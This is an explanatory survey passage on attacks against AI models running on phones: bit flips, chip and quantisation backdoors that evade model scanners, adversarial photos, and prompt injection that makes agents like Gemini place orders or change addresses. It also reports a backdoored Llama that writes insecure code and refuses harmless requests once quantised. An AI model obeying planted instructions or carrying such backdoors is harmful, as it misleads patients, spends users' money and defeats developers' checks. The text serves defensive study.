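Each cell in a phone's main memory holds a bit as a tiny electric charge, which the phone has to refresh many times a second. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of cells so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose or gain charge and their bits flip. The program never writes to those neighbouring rows, so the usual memory permissions don't prevent the change. A flipped bit in one of the model's weights stays flipped until something overwrites it, usually when the phone next loads the model.

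In the simple mole classifier, one flipped bit in the bias (−3, or 11111101) could have any of these effects:

| Bit that flips | New bias | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bit worth 1 | −4 | The app misses the borderline mole B |
| The bit worth 2 | −1 | The app reports the harmless mole C as suspicious |
| The bit worth 4 | −7 | The app never reports a mole as suspicious |
| The sign bit | 125 | The app reports every mole as suspicious |

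Large networks are less sensitive to a random flip because each weight contributes little to the answer. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 random bits in the image classifier ResNet-18 and lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. They used gradients to choose the 13 bits and changed them in software, so the experiment measures the model's fragility but doesn't show that an attacker could flip those bits in real memory.

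### Faults on phones and on other hardware

Researchers have caused faults on real phones, though not to change AI models. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports an attack, separate from the preloader flaw, on the boot ROM of the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a recent chip in many Android phones. The researchers opened the phone and used electromagnetic pulses to gain control at EL3, a privilege level above both the OS kernel and any hypervisor.

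Each attempt took about a second and succeeded 0.1% to 1% of the time, so the average wait would be about 2 to 17 minutes. Developing the attack took from February to May 2025, and someone repeating it would need laboratory equipment and access to the phone's circuit board. Ledger sells a competing product for storing secrets and so benefits from such findings, but MediaTek didn't dispute the result and replied that these attacks were "out of scope" for a consumer chip. A software update can't change the boot ROM in phones already sold.

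Some fault attacks need no equipment. In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo took control of the OS kernel on a Nexus 6 and used the phone's power management to run the processor outside safe limits. The resulting faults let them extract an encryption key from TrustZone's secure world and load code there that they had signed themselves. TZ-LLM isolates the model but leaves the NPU's power management in the main operating system, so a similar attack might corrupt the model's calculations even though the kernel can't reach its memory. This is an inference, and a newer chip could prevent such an attack by refusing unsafe settings.

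Phone memory has also proved vulnerable. In *Drammer* (2016), Van der Veen and colleagues showed that an app with no special permissions could take full control of Android phones without exploiting a software flaw. The app used Rowhammer to flip bits in page tables, which control access to memory. Memory makers then added a defence that refreshes rows at risk, but in *TRRespass* (2020) Frigo and colleagues still found bit flips in several newer phones.

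The direct evidence about AI models comes from larger computers. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used Rowhammer on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers, while the attacker's program and the victim's model shared the card. One flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, which store an exponent separately, and flipping the top bit of the exponent can turn 0.5 into 32,768. A flip can't change an 8-bit integer weight nearly as much, so phone models quantised to this format should be harder to ruin with one flip.

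*DeepStrike* (Luo and colleagues, 2021) attacked a neural-network accelerator more directly. The attackers put their own circuits on the same programmable chip as the accelerator, a type of chip that cloud companies rent out, and used them to disturb the voltage until the model misclassified images. An ordinary phone app can't add circuits to an NPU, so this method doesn't carry over to phones.

### Why side channels mainly threaten secrecy

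Attackers can change what the hardware does by causing faults, or only observe it through a side channel. An NPU draws slightly different amounts of power for different operations, and a running model leaves traces in the processor's cache. DeepCache and the power recordings by Liu and Wang revealed information about models in this way while the models continued to work normally. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian and colleagues measured electromagnetic signals from a Google Coral, an AI accelerator for small devices, and recovered the settings of a model's layers with 99.91% accuracy. They had to hold a probe close to the chip and did not recover the model's weights.

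A copy of the mole model can help with a later attack, but copying the model doesn't change a patient's diagnosis. A side channel threatens integrity more directly if it leaks the secret key that the phone uses to authenticate a model file.

One defence, masking, splits each secret number into random parts and processes them separately, so that power use reveals much less about the secret. With two parts, the NPU has to do at least twice as much work. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey by Huckelberry and colleagues that found masking infeasible on microcontrollers. Phones have far more computing power, but doubling a language model's work would still add a lot of computation.

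### A backdoor divided between the model and the chip

A chip supplier could build in a fault before anyone buys the phone. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works only when a slightly altered model runs on an altered chip. The attacker changes the model's weights so that at most three neurons (units that each compute one number) produce unusually high values when a trigger is present. One hidden circuit monitors a few bits of those values. When it detects the trigger, another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

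Suppose the trigger for the mole app is a red sticker beside the mole. On the altered chip, the sticker makes the app report a melanoma as harmless. On any other chip, the sticker still produces a high value in the chosen neuron, but the attacker has kept that neuron's effect too small to change the final answer. Someone who tested the model on a computer would see correct answers, even with the sticker present.

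With the simplest version of the hardware backdoor, the model misclassified every triggered image on the altered chip, across four sets of test images, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. A version that used several neurons succeeded around 95% of the time. Without the altered chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by a few percent at most.

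Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that scan models for backdoors, found nothing. They look for a trigger that causes wrong answers, but the trigger causes almost none in this model by itself. When the researchers planted the same trigger with an ordinary backdoor method, detection tools caught it almost every time. Retraining the model, even with triggered images, didn't remove the attack and strengthened the neurons' response to the trigger.

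Chip-design software estimated that the hidden circuits take up about 0.1% of the accelerator's area or less, although they increased power use by a few percent in one design. Amgain and colleagues call the circuits practically impossible to detect, but they didn't run any hardware tests. They argue that a tester is unlikely to find the trigger by chance and that normal differences between chips would hide the extra power use. Their evidence that the attack evades model scanners is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it evades chip inspection.

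Altering a phone chip would be difficult. The attacker needs access to the chip's design files or its factory, and must know the model's weights and how the chip arranges the calculation. Someone at the factory would have to change the layout before production without the designer noticing. The designer can compare finished chips with the original layout, but at the scale of current phone chips this is slow and expensive, and it destroys the samples. It may be easier to hide a malicious circuit in a component that the designer buys from another company, because the design used in later checks would already contain the circuit.

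The researchers point to documented backdoors in other kinds of chips, including military ones, but acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in AI accelerators. They studied image classifiers on custom accelerators and left ordinary processors and graphics units out of scope. A phone's NPU runs many models, so the circuit would have to recognise the right neuron in the right model. Developers also update these models often, and an update could change the weights and remove the signal. A chip with its model in ROM would be a better target, since its manufacturer handles both the chip and the model, and the weights never change.

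Someone who wants to mislead one patient would find it far easier to exploit a flaw in a driver than to alter a chip. A state might consider altering a chip worth the effort because one change would reach every phone that uses the chip and no software update could remove it. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security that defenders should inspect manufactured chips and monitor the model's behaviour while it runs.

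### Memory encryption, error correction and redundant checks

Memory encryption protects weights as they move between the SoC and the memory chips. The SoC encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that stays inside the SoC. An attacker who probes the connections or removes a memory chip sees only encrypted data. Memory encryption doesn't stop an attacker who controls the OS kernel, because the SoC decrypts the data for any program with permission to read it.

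Encryption alone makes a bit flip less precise, but the flip can still damage the model. The usual method encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and one flipped bit turns the whole block into random numbers when the SoC decrypts it. An attacker could no longer choose to change a weight from −3 to −4, but would corrupt sixteen 8-bit weights at once.

The SoC can detect the change by storing a tag with each piece of memory. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5%, or 1 GB for an 8 GB model, and reading the tags would slow a model limited by how fast its weights arrive. Because the weights don't change during use, a designer could instead store one hash per 4 KiB, as dm-verity does for storage. The hashes would add only 0.8%, but the NPU would have to fetch and check a whole block before using any of it. Apple already protects a smaller amount of memory in a similar way. Its platform security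 guide describes hardware that encrypts and authenticates the Secure Enclave's memory, including data the Enclave shares with the NPU for face recognition.

Error-correcting memory adds a few check bits to each group of data bits. A common server design adds 8 bits to every 64, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips in the same group may escape detection. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that switching on error correction stopped their attack but slowed AI models by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory. Error correction wouldn't stop an attacker who can write to memory through software, because the memory system calculates correct check bits for whatever value the attacker writes.

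Repeating a signature check in the boot ROM can make a glitch attack take much longer while delaying each start only slightly. If an attacker has to disturb two checks during the same start, and each fault succeeds independently 1% of the time, one attempt in 10,000 works. At one attempt per second, the average time to succeed rises from 100 seconds with one check to almost three hours with two. If each fault succeeds 0.1% of the time, it rises from 17 minutes to nearly 12 days. The maker has to include the second check before manufacturing the chip.

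Repeating a model's calculation takes much more computation. For the mole app, the phone could run the same small classifier on both the NPU and the main processor, and prompt the user to take another photograph if the answers differed. This would catch many temporary faults, and a circuit like HAMLOCK's if it affected only the NPU. It is impractical for a large language model because the main processor is far too slow.

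## Attacks that leave the model unmodified

Premise 4, that an unmodified model behaves as intended, is false even without attacks, because every model makes mistakes. HarmBlock, for example, misses some harmful images. Attackers can also cause wrong answers without tampering with the stored model, its copy in memory or the chip. They can alter the app around the model, choose its input, or plant a fault in the model before its maker signs it.

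### Misleading photographs

In the simple mole classifier, mole B has an irregularity of 0.5, a colour variation of 0.6 and a score of 0.8. If someone lowered both measurements by 0.12, the score would fall by 0.84 (4 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.12) and the app would report the mole as harmless. A person might notice a change that large.

A real classifier works with many more numbers, so an attacker can change each one by much less. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight, and the weights have an average size of 0.002. Changing every value by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-level scale, could then lower the score by 1.2 if each change goes in the direction that lowers it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary camera noise rarely has this effect.

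An attacker could use gradients to choose the direction in which to change an input. Most models on phones don't support computing gradients, but the public models that many developers adapt do.

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen identified the public model behind an app's model and used it to train a look-alike. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so images crafted to mislead the look-alike often mislead the app too. The attacker can do all this with their own copy of the app, and the victim's phone is involved only when the crafted image has to reach its camera or app.

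Huang and Chen started with 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 53 that contained adapted public models. Their attacks succeeded against 38 of these (71.7%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. An attack counted as successful if the app misclassified images crafted for a chosen category and people didn't notice the changes. The other attacks failed because the app didn't include a list of its categories, or because there were too few photographs of a rare subject, such as prostate cancer, to train the look-alike model.

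The 71.7% is a share of apps, not of images. In separate tests on models that Huang and Chen trained themselves, their best method worked on 78% of images of stop signs but only 24% of images of aeroplanes. When they crafted the images on the public model without adapting it, the rates fell to 34% and 6%. Earlier, in *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen misled all 10 apps they tried by finding similar public models. Both studies are old and cover image models in ordinary apps.

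Hiding the model makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Researchers who extracted SafetyCore's classifier could then make it misclassify inputs, but an attacker doesn't always need the weights. Huang and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues, who recorded an app's outputs for many inputs, trained a substitute model on them, and used the substitute to craft images that caused errors in the original. Hu and colleagues attacked models in iPhone apps using the Android versions of the same apps. A model in a TEE, or even in ROM, would still return outputs to its user, so an attacker could collect them in the same way on their own phone.

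### Prompt injection and Apple's language model

An attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary text. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of those from its developer or user. The injection is indirect if the text comes from an outside source, such as a web page that the user asked the model to summarise.

The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the web page as one sequence of words. An operating system can mark a page of memory as data, and the processor will not run it as code. Developers can also label part of a prompt as data, but the model may still follow instructions in that part.

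RSAC, which organises the RSA Conference on computer security, tested such an attack on the language model built into Apple's operating systems. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attacker who controls part of an email or web page that an app passes to the model, and who doesn't need the phone, the model's weights or a malicious app.

The researchers assembled 100 test prompts at random. Each contained a task that a developer might set, such as correcting spelling, some harmless text from Wikipedia, and a planted instruction to produce a particular offensive or harmful text. Apple appears to filter everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. An attack succeeded if it got past both filters and made the model produce the attacker's text instead of doing its task. This happened in 76% of the tests.

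The researchers sent the prompts to the model through Apple's official interface and didn't attack apps on other people's phones. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that an attacker might reach health data through a fitness app, but this is an inference from the tests. The possible harm depends on what the app lets the model do. If an app only corrects spelling, a successful attack puts an unwanted sentence on the screen.

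RSAC estimated that 100,000 to more than a million people were already using apps that the attack could affect. The estimate is rough because it starts from the number of reviews in Apple's App Store and assumes that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one. RSAC had seen no real attacks of this kind.

RSAC told Apple about the problem on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC doesn't explain what Apple changed or give the attack's success rate on the new versions. The update is a good reason to think this particular attack no longer works, but not that the model resists prompt injection in general.

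### Changing the app around the model

An altered app can also give wrong answers even when the model is unmodified. Suppose an attacker changes the mole app to halve the range of colours in each photograph before the model receives it. Mole B's colour variation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and its score from 0.8 to −0.1, so the app reports it as harmless. The attacker could instead make the app display "harmless" whatever the score.

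*Beyond the Model* (2023) tested changes to the code that prepares images. Sang, Huang and colleagues collected 517 Google Play apps with TensorFlow Lite models and focused on the 320 that used ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made AI functions. Their method inserted code into 261 of these (81.56%). The attacker doesn't need to understand the model, and renaming the app's functions to make its code hard to read didn't prevent the attack.

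The 261 apps that the paper calls "successfully attacked" are those that accepted the new code, whether or not they gave wrong answers. Sang and colleagues say most of the apps they then tested stopped working properly, but do not give a number. They show results for two apps, in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background failed after the code changed the image's rotation. They also found that enlarging the image slowed face detection in a sample program from Google.

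As with any repackaged app, the victim would have to install the altered app separately, so this attack is unlikely to harm a careful user. But the attacker doesn't need control of the OS kernel, and moving the model out of the app wouldn't prevent the attack. If the altered app sent the wrong photograph to a system service such as AICore, the service would run the unmodified model on it.

The argument for embedded models has a gap here. The patient can get a wrong diagnosis even if the stored model, the OS kernel and the hardware are all sound and the model responds correctly to the image it receives. Premise 1 would have to cover the app's code as well as the model to close this gap.

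### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

A valid signature shows who approved a model but not whether the model is sound. A developer may unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor that quantisation activates.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If it rounds to whole numbers, 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11. An attacker can therefore choose weights that make the model work well before rounding and badly afterwards.

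Suppose a supplier sells the mole app's developer a model with weights of 4.4 and 3.4 and a bias of −3.6. Rounding turns these into 4, 3 and −4.

| Mole | Score before rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3, suspicious | 1.3, suspicious |
| B | 0.64, suspicious | −0.2, harmless |
| C | −1.7, harmless | −2.3, harmless |

A developer who tests the model before rounding sees three correct answers, but the version on patients' phones misses mole B.

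In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues used rounding to hide the dormant backdoor described earlier, which also needs a trigger. In three standard image classifiers, the trigger worked almost every time after TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile converted the weights from 32 to 8 bits. Four backdoor detection tools found nothing in the 32-bit models, and two of them also missed the backdoor in the 8-bit versions. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting its software couldn't prevent the attack, because the cause is rounding itself.

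*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended the attack to language models. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) then made it work with GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, which can run language models on phones. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to misbehave in different ways after quantisation to about 4 bits. Quantisation alone activated the behaviour, so no trigger was necessary.

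| Behaviour | Before quantisation | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Program code without detected security flaws | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1.4% | 24.2% |

The original Llama model wrote code without detected flaws only 71.5% of the time, so the manipulated version looked safer than the original until somebody quantised it. That person may be an honest volunteer who converts popular models and shares the results. Egashira and colleagues tested the models directly, not inside phone apps, and don't report finding a manipulated one in circulation.

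A dishonest converter can also create a backdoor in a sound model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. A developer who lets another company convert a model has to trust that company as much as the model's supplier.

One simple defence is to add small random numbers, called noise, to the weights before quantising them. In the example, adding 0.15 to the bias changes it from −3.6 to −3.45, which rounds to −3, and the app recognises mole B again. Ma and colleagues found that this could remove their backdoor, and Egashira and colleagues found that it worked against theirs. But the right amount of noise differed by a factor of ten between two language models, and too much made the models less capable.

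*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes a more precise repair, which compares the results of the original and quantised models on harmless text and adds a small correction where they differ most. In tests of three kinds of attack on Llama 3.2 3B, the quantised models complied with 85% to 91% of harmful requests that the full-precision model was meant to refuse. The full repair reduced this to about 1% or less, and a version that needs only about 3.2% more memory reduced it to between 0% and 3.3%.

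The repair can't remove a fault that the model had before quantisation. It also needs the original weights, which a developer may have but a phone's user usually doesn't. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the exact file they ship. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) criticises research on backdoor defences for testing mostly full-precision models, although the models people use are often quantised. Even a test of the final file can miss a backdoor if the tester doesn't know its trigger.

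### When the model can act

A person may question a misled classifier's wrong answer, but a misled AI agent can do harm before anyone sees an answer, because it can open apps, type and tap buttons for the user.

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their messages, and one message contains a planted instruction. The worst result may be a false summary if the agent can only read messages, but if it can also use a shopping app, the message might make it spend money. Google warns on its support page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that hidden instructions could make its agent place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address.

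The sender of such a message doesn't have to break into the phone. *MobileProbe* (2026) notes that Android's app sandbox largely prevents outsiders from hiding instructions in another app's screens the way attackers can on web pages. The sandbox doesn't block messages and other content that people can legitimately send. *MobileWorldSafety*, a set of tests for phone agents, assumes this kind of attacker, who controls only the content the agent encounters in ordinary apps and can't change the user's request or the agent's own instructions.

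Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* summarises two studies in which the security company SafeBreach demonstrated such attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, one using calendar invitations and the other text messages. According to eWeek's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, Gemini followed planted commands without alerting the user, despite Google's protections. SafeBreach told Google about the attacks before publishing. The studies are good evidence that the assistant could be misled through everyday apps, but they don't show that the model running on the phone was responsible.

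Permissions limit what a misled agent can do. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* advises developers not to give a model a whole contact list, even if the app has permission to read it. The app can instead offer a function that looks up one contact by name. A planted instruction might still make the model reveal one telephone number, but it couldn't make the model copy the entire list in one step. This protection works even if the model is fooled, because ordinary code enforces the limit.

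Confirmation gives the user a chance to stop an action. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that Gemini automates a task only when the user asks and can use only the apps that the user allows. Gemini also asks for confirmation before purchases, according to AndroidGuys' *Google Details Security and Privacy Framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android*. The confirmation screen should take the price and address from the order itself, because a misled model could describe the order falsely. Asking too often would weaken the protection, since people may start approving requests without reading them.

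Developers can also separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents that read Android screens, recommends treating text on the screen as untrusted unless the user has authorised it. A model may still obey instructions in text labelled as untrusted, even when told to ignore them. A stricter design would use ordinary code to record the source of each piece of text and block purchases the user hadn't requested. Huang and colleagues propose tracking sources in this way, along with single-task permissions, a way to undo sensitive actions, and a record of what the agent did.

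Google (2025) combines several defenses in Gemini, including training on hostile examples and filters that look for planted instructions. Google says these defenses make attacks more difficult and expensive, which is a more defensible claim than saying they make attacks impossible.

### The defenders' reply

Verified boot and restricted drivers keep the right model on the phone. Phone makers never designed them to stop misleading photographs or emails, but they do limit how long an attack lasts. An altered model could give wrong answers for months, whereas a crafted photograph produces one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged for the next patient.

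RSAC also sees a security advantage in Apple's decision to put the model under the operating system's control. As far as its researchers could tell, apps can't read the weights or get around the filters by calling the model directly. Apple could also strengthen the protections for every app at once, although each device owner still had to install the update.

Restarting the phone is a weaker remedy for attacks on agents. It restores approved system software, but it doesn't cancel an order the agent has placed or retrieve a message it has sent. The kernel's access rules still help, since a misled agent can't open another app's private files unless it has permission.

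Verified boot does not help if the model already contained a backdoor when the maker signed it. It would protect the backdoor from removal and load it again after every restart.
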